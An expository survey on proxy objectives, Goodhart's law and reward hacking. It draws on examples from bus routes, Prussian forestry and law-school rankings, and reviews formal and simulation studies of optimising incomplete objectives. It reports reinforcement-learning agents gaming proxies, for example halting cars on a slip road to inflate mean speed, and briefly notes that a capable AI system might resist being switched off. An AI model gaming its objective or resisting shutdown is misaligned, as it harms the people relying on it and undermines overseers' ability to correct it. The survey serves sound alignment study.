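# Proxy objectives and the loss of unmeasured values in automated systems

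## What a proxy objective is and what it can leave out

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system works to improve in place of something people care about but cannot measure as easily. For example, ambulance services use response time, warehouses use units packed per hour, and bus operators use travel time. The full value is everything that the affected people or the designer care about in the outcome, measured or not; in mathematical papers it is called "true utility". An unmeasured value is any part of the full value that the proxy objective leaves out. A proxy failure occurs when further improvement in the proxy objective lowers the full value. Whether and how soon this happens depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how long a system searches for outcomes that score better on the proxy objective.

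People used proxy objectives long before they had computers to optimize them. The philosopher Sven Neth lists familiar cases in *Against Proxy Optimization*: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citations for good research. A proxy can fall short of the full value in several ways. It may cover only some of the things that matter, which Neth calls a subset proxy. It may cover all of them but weigh them crudely, for instance by simply adding two quantities when one matters far more. Or it may track something that nobody cares about in itself but that correlates with what they do care about.

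### An invented example

Suppose a bus line removes some stops to speed up the route. A thousand riders save 2 minutes each. Sixty riders have a longer walk and lose 15 minutes each. Twenty people cannot manage the walk and stop travelling.

The operator's proxy objective is total travel time, computed from the trips people make. The saving is 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 minutes and the loss is 60 × 15 = 900 minutes, so the metric shows a net gain of 1,100 minutes. It leaves out the 20 people who gave up their trips, because a person who makes no trip has no travel time. If their trips were slower than average, their absence also lowers the average travel time, which makes the operator's results look better.

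The unmeasured loss would cancel the 1,100-minute gain if it averaged the equivalent of 55 minutes per person across the 20 people. Missing a hospital appointment is plausibly worse than losing 55 minutes, and skipping a trip to buy a newspaper is probably less bad. So removing the stops may still have been the right decision, but the operator cannot tell from the metric. One could also object, on behalf of the 60, that taking a quarter of an hour from one person matters more than saving the same total time in small amounts across eight others. That objection is about how to weight the losses, since the data already include the 60.

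Several different things can go missing when the stops close, and they need different remedies.

The objective does not include whether people can travel at all. The operator could add this, perhaps as a floor, which is a minimum level of some value that the system must maintain whatever the gain on its objective. For example, the operator could require every home on the route to be within 400 metres of a stop.

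Local knowledge is what people learn by living or working in a place and seldom write down in a form a system can use. A driver may know that a quiet stop is at the foot of a hill that ices over in January, and that if the stop closed, the people who board there would be likely to fall on the way to the next one. Boarding counts do not record this. Even if the operator cares about falls and has included them in the objective, the decision can still go wrong because the system lacks this information.

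A proxy can also leave out lived use, meaning what people actually do in a place or a job rather than what it was planned for. The plan treats the bus stop as a boarding point, but a few pensioners sit in the shelter most mornings, and the kiosk next to it depends on their business. More accurate boarding counts would not capture this use, because the plan has no category for people who sit in the shelter and never board a bus.

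If the driver pulls up at the closed stop anyway, that is an override, a person's decision to depart from what the system recommends or instructs.

### Why organisations reduce many aims to one number

One reason people rely on a single metric despite the risks is that decision-makers often lack specialist knowledge. An article from the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin (2014), a research institute, traces the growth of decision by numbers to the division of labour. The more specialists a society has, the more often someone without their knowledge must divide money among them. Indicators such as return on sales or the proportion of women let that person compare a hospital with a tyre factory and a museum, because anyone can see which of two numbers is larger. The article concedes that indicators may only appear to make up for the missing knowledge.

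Distance is another reason for relying on explicit rules and figures. The historian of science Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance". Tacit knowledge works well inside a close-knit group whose members trust one another, but rules and figures are easier to communicate to outsiders such as head office, the legislature and the newspapers.

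The reason Porter stresses most, there and in the book *Trust in Numbers* (1995), is distrust. Income tax is one example. If the state merely asked citizens for their fair share, they would dwell on their hardships. If experts set each person's share, they might do better than the rules, but people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So the state relies on detailed rules, and tax codes grow longer. Cost-benefit analysis has a similar history. The US Army Corps of Engineers long built dams and canals within a patronage system, under congressmen who wanted projects for their districts and did not look closely at the sums. A 1936 act then required benefits to exceed costs before any flood-control project could go ahead. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public competition, attacked the Corps's figures in hearings. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a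 rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, used different methods to assess the same dam, got contradictory answers, and fought publicly for more than a decade. That fight led to uniform methods, which the engineers adopted because they needed figures their opponents could not dismiss as mere judgement, not because they especially liked counting.

Numbers can protect weak people as well as exposed agencies. In Porter and Florin's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter imagines a welfare office where a few officials award benefits by their own sense of need. Without any ill will, they may well give more weight to the suffering of people close to them, and the applicants they see as different fare worst. A points score leaves out much about an applicant, including some things that should not affect the decision.

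Relying on standard figures leaves less room for discretion. Leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often mislead and need an expert's interpretation. They largely lost, because regulators feared for investors' confidence. Porter adds that plenty of judgement still goes on out of sight, behind the routine. Nobody has a clean solution, because people who are given back the discretion to use local knowledge can also use it to help a friend.

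### How a good measure goes bad

The best-known warning about targets comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the wording most people know, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more weight a social indicator has in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law concerns a measure that stops being informative, while Campbell's also covers harm to what is being measured,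 such as a school that gets worse as its test scores become less informative.

Neither law explains how the breakdown happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

In the *regressional* case, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing the highest scorers selects for luck as well as merit, so they tend to be worse than their scores suggest. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate who scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Taller players still tend to be better, which makes this the mildest of the mechanisms, but it affects every inexact measure.

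In the extremal case, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so a rule that predicts storm damage from its readings will fail in the strongest storms, which matter most.

In the causal case, the intervention itself breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Wind measurements show where to build windmills, but building too many in one place slows the wind. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything.

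A proxy can fail in an *adversarial* way when other people have aims of their own and respond to the measure. In the stock example, British authorities in colonial India reportedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people reportedly bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed", and it is best taken as a parable.

The bus line does not fit neatly under any of these. Nobody cheated, and the thousand riders do get home sooner, but the objective leaves something out. Neth's subset proxy has the same problem, and a theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, fully optimising such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

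Optimising a proxy more strongly can help the underlying goal, do nothing for it, or harm it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between proxy and target does not establish that maximising one maximises the other, but also that the known mechanisms do not imply that stronger optimisation always does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect depends heavily on the gap between goal and measure, and in particular on how often that gap is enormous (its "tail"). Depending on the tail, over-optimising may be merely useless for the goal (the weak law) or actively harmful (the strong law). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimising the proxy remains useful when extreme values of the goal itself are more common than extreme errors.

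### Knowledge that stays on the spot

All four mechanisms assume a regulator who knows the goal but lacks a good measure of it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) started from a different problem: the facts a planner needs do not exist in any one place. The essay's key notion is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows of an idle machine. Hayek argued that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians produce totals by lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a local decision may depend on those differences. The planner must therefore find some way to leave the decision to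 the "man on the spot".

Hayek went on to say that the man on the spot does not know enough either, because he cannot see how his choices fit into the wider economy. He also needs prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, most of them without ever learning why. In his classic essay on dispersed knowledge, Hayek is therefore also defending the use of a number. But a price reflects the actions of thousands of people, so those who know something the others do not can change it by acting on what they know. The 20 former bus riders cannot change the operator's travel-time total in this way, though a count of fares would at least have dropped when they left.

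A well-known historical case comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia saw forests mainly as revenue. According to The Markup's *How Certain Algorithms to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, their surveys counted only the trees that would make saleable wood. They then remade the forests to suit these surveys by clearing the underbrush and planting a single species all at once, often in straight lines so the trees were easy to count. Scott calls this quality legibility, meaning that the state has arranged a forest, town or population so that officials can easily monitor and control it. The first generation of trees did very well, but timber production was collapsing by the second because the soil had lost the decaying underbrush that fed it, and uniform rows of one species fell easily to disease and storms.

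The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, describes how neighbouring villages also lost out. They had lived partly off the forest's game and medicinal herbs, and their economies collapsed. The plan treated the forest as timber and left out this lived use. The bus operator's figures will never show what was lost, but the timber figures eventually did, about a century late, because the timber depended on the soil, which the plan did not measure.

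Scott contrasted *techne*, or rule-bound technical knowledge, with *metis*, the practical knowledge that comes only from long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks. Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, an essay written after Scott's death, admires the critique but doubts that it offers an alternative. Abstract categories and standards made modern states and long-distance markets possible, and almost nobody, peasants included, wants to go back. Alexander is more critical of the book. By Scott's own admission, the old unplanned cities had life expectancies in the forties, scientific farming multiplied yields, and even modern timber plantations seem to do well. Scott holds that disaster requires four conditions together: a state that wants legibility, an ideology of sweeping rational redesign, authoritarian power, and a civil society too weak to resist. Some cases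 still fit this account poorly, such as Japan's Meiji Restoration, which changed nearly everything at once and succeeded. The forest example shows that counting one thing can ruin others, and eventually the thing counted. It is very weak evidence of how often this happens, because Scott went looking for failures.

### When people adopt the number

So far the full value has stayed fixed while the proxy drifted away from it, but the value can also change. In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends skipped the opera because it offered too few steps. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art. By the paper's definition, value capture occurs when an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; the agent's surroundings offer a simplified, often quantified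 version of them; and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning.

The paper's main case is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions (corporate law, scholarship, service to a poor neighbourhood), and applicants had to think about which they wanted. Afterwards, most applicants wanted the "best" school, meaning the highest ranked. Incentives could explain the schools' behaviour, since a fall in rank lost them donations and students. Incentives explain the applicants' behaviour less well, because many seemed to care about rank directly. They also fail to explain why governments became absorbed in their place on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which carried no concrete reward.

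A person can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone who wears the Fitbit for a few months, then asks whether the walking has made life better and changes the target if it hasn't, is still in charge of it. Nguyen does not hold that capture is always wrong, either. Step counts do get people to walk, and many buy the device hoping for that push. The drawback is that values made to be counted across a large institution have not been fitted to anyone's particular life. An organisation also needs someone who still holds the full value to notice when a proxy fails. If the bus company's planners have come to mean "minutes saved" when they say "good service", nobody there will look for the 20.

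### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can use a mathematical model to prove that proxy failure follows from stated assumptions, but a real bus company may not meet those assumptions. In a simulation, the researcher specifies the full value and can watch it fall while the proxy rises, which nobody can do in a city. But the researcher also designs the simulated world, and the result may depend on that design. City-planning archives record what officials counted and sometimes what residents told them at the time. They seldom show what would have happened under another objective, and historians study disasters more than schemes that went well.

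Workplace injury records cover many people and can show whether injuries are more common where output targets are tight, although heavy work may explain both. A field experiment can separate the effect of the targets from that of heavy work by assigning targets at random, but it usually covers one firm for a few months. Under algorithmic management, software does some or all of the assigning, scheduling, monitoring, evaluating or paying for work that managers used to do. In surveys and interviews, workers managed this way can report things that the software doesn't record. How far their answers apply to other workers depends on who agreed to take part, and a survey taken only once cannot separate the effect of the software from that of a bad employer.

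## Mathematical models of optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves, for a simple model, that fully optimising a subset proxy drives everything the proxy omits to the lowest possible level. In the model, a person wants the world changed and a robot makes the changes. The robot can be any automated system, and the person can be a company. The person cares about more things than anyone could list, so the robot works from a partial list.

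### How the model works

A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The state's full value to the person, *U*, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, and a function *C* measures how much of them each state uses. *C* also rises with every attribute, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a lower bound. The proxy objective depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot moves through possible states until it maximises the proxy.

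The first theorem is that if this process settles on some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If the robot settled while an omitted attribute, such as the variety of content on a website, was still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce that variety slightly without changing the proxy. This would free resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy, so the robot had not reached the best score. The argument depends on the omitted attribute using resources that the included ones could use. If a bench in a bus shelter takes none of the operator's time or money, the proof gives no reason to expect the bench to disappear.

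Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks posts or videos for users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the full value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

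Suppose the lower bounds are all zero and the site starts at (1, 1, 6, 6), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose also that the system raises revenue and engagement equally, and cuts diversity and well-being equally once the spare resources run out.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy objective | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|
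| 1 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works well for the first half of the optimisation. After that the full value falls, slowly at first. In the final step, the proxy gains 0.14 while the full value loses 1.86.

Full value rises and then falls because the attributes' sensitivities change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define sensitivity as the full value an attribute adds per unit of resources it uses. The constraint squares each number, so the more there is of an attribute, the more resources an extra unit uses. At the start, extra revenue adds six times as much full value per unit of resources as extra diversity, so favouring revenue raises full value. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point, every trade lowers full value while the proxy keeps rising.

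The second theorem gives a general condition, which Neth calls Compactness, for this kind of damage. Ignoring the lower bounds, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a full value of at least *u* must form a compact set for every number *u*. A set of states is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for any incomplete proxy and any value *u*, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually bring the full value down to *u* or below if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

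The proof of the guarantee extends the earlier argument. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among the possible states worth at least *u*. Moving a small amount from an omitted attribute to a counted one raises the score further, so the new state's full value must be below *u*. A robot heading for the top score therefore ends up in a state worth less than *u*. The lower bound matters because the omitted attribute must have room to fall.

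### Worse than what?

By the designers' measure, the site in the table rose from 14 to 14.14. Full optimisation lost most of the available gain but still left the site slightly better off. Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem cannot rule this out. The theorem guarantees a loss only if some lower bound is low enough, and in a real case that condition may not hold.

Neth's own example has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, the full value is *x* + *y*, and a state is possible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so optimising it always ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. The full value therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the process starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Neth writes of the second case that "the lower bound rescues us". If beauty could fall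 to −1, the full value would end at about 3.3, and the process would lead to a loss from (2, 2) as well.

So Compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail in practice. Neth argues that it is also too strong, because it excludes any full value that has a worst possible level. Suppose we pass *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, and the optimiser ends in the same bad corner. But every state is now worth at least 0, including states in which beauty falls without limit, so the set is no longer compact and the theorem doesn't apply. Since Compactness can fail after a change of scale that leaves the problem intact, it probably doesn't identify the cause.

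Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every possible state with the highest full value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy pushes every omitted attribute to its minimum, so it then cannot reach the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then leaves things worse than they are today. Neither condition requires an exact scale of value, since Minimal Balance requires only a best state and Actual Balance requires only a ranking.

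The website satisfies Minimal Balance, because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on where it starts. If either diversity or well-being is zero, the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.32. A site that starts with a total value of 14 could therefore lose all its diversity and still end with a higher value. A site that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) has a value of 18, which is more than it could reach without diversity or well-being, so it satisfies Actual Balance. Its value first climbs to 20 but ends at 14.14, well below where it started. Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. A site that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with a value of 16, doesn't satisfy it and still ends up worse off.

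Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable full value minus the value that full optimisation of the proxy delivers, which is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 from either start. Finding and using the full value is worthwhile if doing so would use up less value than that. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the status quo minus what the proxy delivers, which is −0.14 from the first start and 3.86 from the second. Optimising the proxy from the first start is therefore a failure by the ideal measure but a slight improvement on the status quo. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also compares results with a status quo. It defines reward hacking, the machine-learning term for this sort of failure, as doing worse on the true objective than a base policy, which in its traffic example is typical human driving.

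Actual Balance seems plausible for the bus line, where the omitted attribute is whether people who struggle to walk can travel at all. At its minimum, none of them could, and few people would accept that however many minutes it saved. But closing a handful of stops leaves the line far from that minimum, and these theorems describe only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. They can't show whether an operator who closes three stops and then leaves the route alone has made a mistake.

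### A disastrous proxy exists, but is it likely?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies are incomplete, so a natural response is to make them more accurate. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a proxy would have to be. They imagine researchers who can guarantee that an agent's values pass some test of closeness to human values, and who then let the agent optimise with increasing power. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as the agent's power grows, whichever optimisation method it uses.

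In the simplest setting, the world has finitely many states, each worth between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states that the agent may value wrongly. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass as soon as the test allows a single error. If people regard some states as perfect, the test can allow more errors before a catastrophic proxy can pass. At least when people assign three or more different values, such a proxy must misjudge every perfect state and overrate the worst one.

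Their example is a railway junction with two switches and two approaching trains.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings but still crashes the trains. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so ten switches give 1,024. The designers would have to get all 1,024 right to exclude every catastrophic proxy.

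The result is worse for a continuous world, where some catastrophic proxy meets the accuracy requirement no matter how small the tolerated error is, or how small the share of the world where the proxy may exceed it. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the human values at the worst state. Random checks almost never land on the spike, but a powerful optimiser will find it.

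Cross and colleagues also consider a *tradeoff proxy*, which includes all the attributes that people value but may weight them differently. For example, a restaurant agent's objective may include both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet the agent may still end up serving as many dreadful meals as it can. The frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If any of these states is bad, there is a tradeoff proxy that leads to it.

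In the website example, the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but counts revenue twice as heavily as each of the others. Full optimisation then gives a full value of 18.9, close to the maximum of 20. If revenue counts a hundred times as heavily, the full value is about 10.3, which is worse than if the proxy left out diversity and well-being. Both are tradeoff proxies, and we can't tell from the theorem alone which one a designer is likely to write.

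These proofs show that passing the test cannot by itself guarantee safety, but they don't show that a system that passes is probably dangerous. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and admit that the proxy with the spike is "not particularly natural". To estimate the probability of danger, one would need to know how often training or design produces each possible proxy. They suggest assuming that simpler value functions are more likely, but the resulting odds depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

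The same caution applies to a well-known result in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. For example, a robot might have to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen that matter equally, with a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but hackable if it can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, then scores 0.5 on the proxy, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth twice as much. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards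 gives every policy the same value. When only a finite set of policies is available, other unhackable proxies always exist. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because an optimiser may never come across two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat both the designer's true preferences and the agent's environment as random draws. They also compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that knows nothing is useless but harmless because it just falls over, whereas a supremely capable robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, probably with terrible results. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes tends towards catastrophe, unless the designer supplies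 a prohibitive amount of information about what people want.

This is a claim about likelihood, and it is stronger than the one Cross and colleagues make. It depends heavily on the assumptions that almost all outcomes are nearly worthless and that the agent knows its surroundings well enough to find the one that scores best. Those assumptions may fit a future superintelligence. They are a poorer fit for software that chooses among bus timetables, because it can only produce a timetable, and many timetables are tolerable.

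### When weak incentives are best

Economists studied a similar problem decades earlier, with employees instead of robots. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on whatever it can measure. The burden on the worker depends on total effort, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on another harder to give. In their main illustration, a school can test basic skills but cannot measure whether a teacher encourages curiosity or clear thinking. A bonus for test scores therefore makes the teacher work harder, but also makes time on anything untested harder to give.

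The best bonus must account for both effects. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills and an extra hour on higher-order thinking are each worth 10 to the school, and each extra hour on basics displaces 0.6 of an hour on thinking. The school gains 10 and loses 6, so the bonus should be 4 per hour even if the test is perfectly accurate. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation this is *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂), where the *B*s are the values of the two tasks and the ratio of *C*s is the rate of displacement. An inaccurate test lowers the bonus further if the teacher dislikes risky pay. If each hour on basics displaces a full hour on thinking, the best bonus is zero. If work on one kind of teaching makes the other easier, the best bonus is higher than 10.

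Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus. In another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's cases, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and a job done with no care is worthless. The builder can switch effort freely between speed and care, so any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all effort into speed. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to prefer either and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. This result depends on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and may even enjoy it. Otherwise, the builder would do no work for a fixed fee.

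Strong incentives make sense when the employer can check everything important, or when the worker bears the consequences of neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants' future returns, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. An employer can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with a large bonus and the rest to another on a flatter wage. These pay practices fit the model, though other explanations may fit too. For example, deadline bonuses are rare in home renovation, but Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that this could be because customers keep changing the design.

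Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems. They assume that a system responds partly to its evaluators' score and partly to what its designers want. Effort on the unscored aspects of quality then falls below the ideal level. This is closer to Neth's ideal loss than to actual loss, since a system can neglect something relative to the ideal and still improve on what came before. They also argue that the gap widens as systems use more tools, because evaluators must check how each pair of tools works together, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 4,950 with a hundred.

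### Changing the objective, or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to have the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in full value. Starting from (1, 1, 6, 6), the website would keep diversity and well-being at 6 and reach a full value of 19.48, almost the best possible. A looser version sets a floor for each omitted attribute, and even a rough floor helps a lot in this example. If neither diversity nor well-being may fall below 3, fully optimising the proxy gives a full value of 18.8 instead of 14.14. But someone has to notice when an attribute reaches its floor, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

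Their other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and tells the robot to pursue the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. On the website, that means pursuing revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stopping. If the designers next check the site and find it at (7, 7, 1, 1), they should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being.

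Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each such step raises the full value if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with how often the person checks. The first condition is essential because a wasteful robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. If the person must plan for that worst case, the best choice is to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing. In a further version, which combines updating with the first remedy, the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others constant. This process converges on the best possible state.

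Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out. The person must be able to measure every attribute, since any of them may need to enter the proxy at some point. To work out sensitivities, they must also know how the full value responds to each attribute. People use proxies precisely because they can't do these things. The result also relies on Compactness, which oddly excludes values that have a worst level. The objection is strongest against the claim that the best possible state can be reached. To make an ordinary improvement, designers only have to know which attributes currently matter most for the resources they use. Residents or workers may be able to judge that without assigning numbers, although they may disagree.

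*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more recent but weaker guarantee. Under certain conditions, the best policy for a repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. The theorem does not bound how far the repaired proxy's policy falls short of the ideal.

Neth has more sympathy for a simpler rule he calls "chill optimization", in which a designer builds the best proxy they can, pursues it until things get worse, then stops, looks for a better proxy and tries again. This requires only a sense of whether life is getting better or worse. It limits the damage but doesn't guarantee any improvement, since the full value may fall from the start. Marklund and colleagues reach a related conclusion. In their model, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. Cross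 and colleagues suggest avoiding maximisation altogether, for instance with quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options.

Knowing when to stop is hard, as Neth acknowledges. People may abandon a helpful policy because things got worse for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a natural disaster. An agency may have a legal duty to carry on even after its staff see the harm, and a capable AI system might resist being switched off. The damage may also appear late. For example, a Prussian forester who had promised to stop as soon as the timber suffered would have kept planting single-species rows for decades.

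## Simulation experiments on proxy failure and on limits to optimisation

Researchers who simulate proxy failure can measure the loss exactly, because they write down the full value as a formula. That formula includes only values they have thought of, and even the ones they hide from the system are measured. Their experiments can therefore show how a proxy fails when something is missing, but not what is missing from a real bus operator's objective.

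### Holding cars back at a merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained reinforcement-learning agents on each proxy and scored the agents on the true objective.

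In one traffic task, cars on a slip road have to join a busy highway. A program that imitates human drivers controls most of the cars, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. The true objective is short commutes with little speeding up and slowing down. The proxy replaces commute time with mean speed, a seemingly similar measure. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. Mean speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to make room, but mean commute time also rose because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

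Mean speed and mean travel time can rise together. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that nineteen cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all twenty travel at 28 metres per second. If it stays put, the other nineteen travel at 30 and the mean speed is 28.5, because the stopped car counts for only a twentieth of the mean. But its travel time has no upper limit, so a long enough wait also raises the mean travel time.

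Other proxies included the right factors but weighted them wrongly, for instance by penalising lane changes too little. One measured speed only near the merge. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases performance dropped suddenly. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies for their flaws, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

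Besides larger networks, finer control over actions and longer training can also increase optimisation pressure. In a traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true score while the proxy score stayed roughly level. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true score with either proxy, but longer training on one proxy first raised the true score and then lowered it.

Designers cannot rule out proxy failure by checking that the proxy and the true objective rise and fall together. Pan and colleagues found proxy failure even where the two had a strong positive correlation. In the cases they checked, only mean speed at the merge correlated negatively with the true objective. The correlations were also higher early in training than later, so an early check would have been falsely reassuring.

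In the insulin task, whether a result counts as a failure depends on which objective the researcher treats as the true one. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true objective was the expected cost of treatment, which might be the priority for a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, this treatment cost more overall, so Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure, though a well-insured patient would probably consider it a success.

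### Scoring a neighbourhood plan

In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to lay out schools, clinics, shops, offices and parks in neighbourhoods of about four square kilometres. The agent places one facility at a time and receives a score only when the plan is complete.

The score for land use is a weighted sum of two numbers. *Service* is the share of five needs (education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment) that can be met within 500 metres of a residential zone in a straight line, averaged over all the zones. A zone with a school, a clinic and a shop nearby but no office or entertainment scores 0.6. *Ecology* is the share of residential land within 300 metres of a park or open space. The agent also planned roads in a made-up neighbourhood without side streets. The score for roads rewards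 density and good connections, and penalises dead ends and road segments longer than 600 metres or shorter than 100.

Eight professional planners from Britain and China planned the same two Beijing neighbourhoods as the agent. In Huilongguan, the agent matched the best planner's service score of 0.71, and its ecology score was about 18% higher than the best planner's. The human average for service was 0.64. In Dahongmen, the agent beat the best planner by about 14% on service and 15% on ecology. Once trained, the agent needed less than a second per plan, compared with 50 to 100 minutes for a person.

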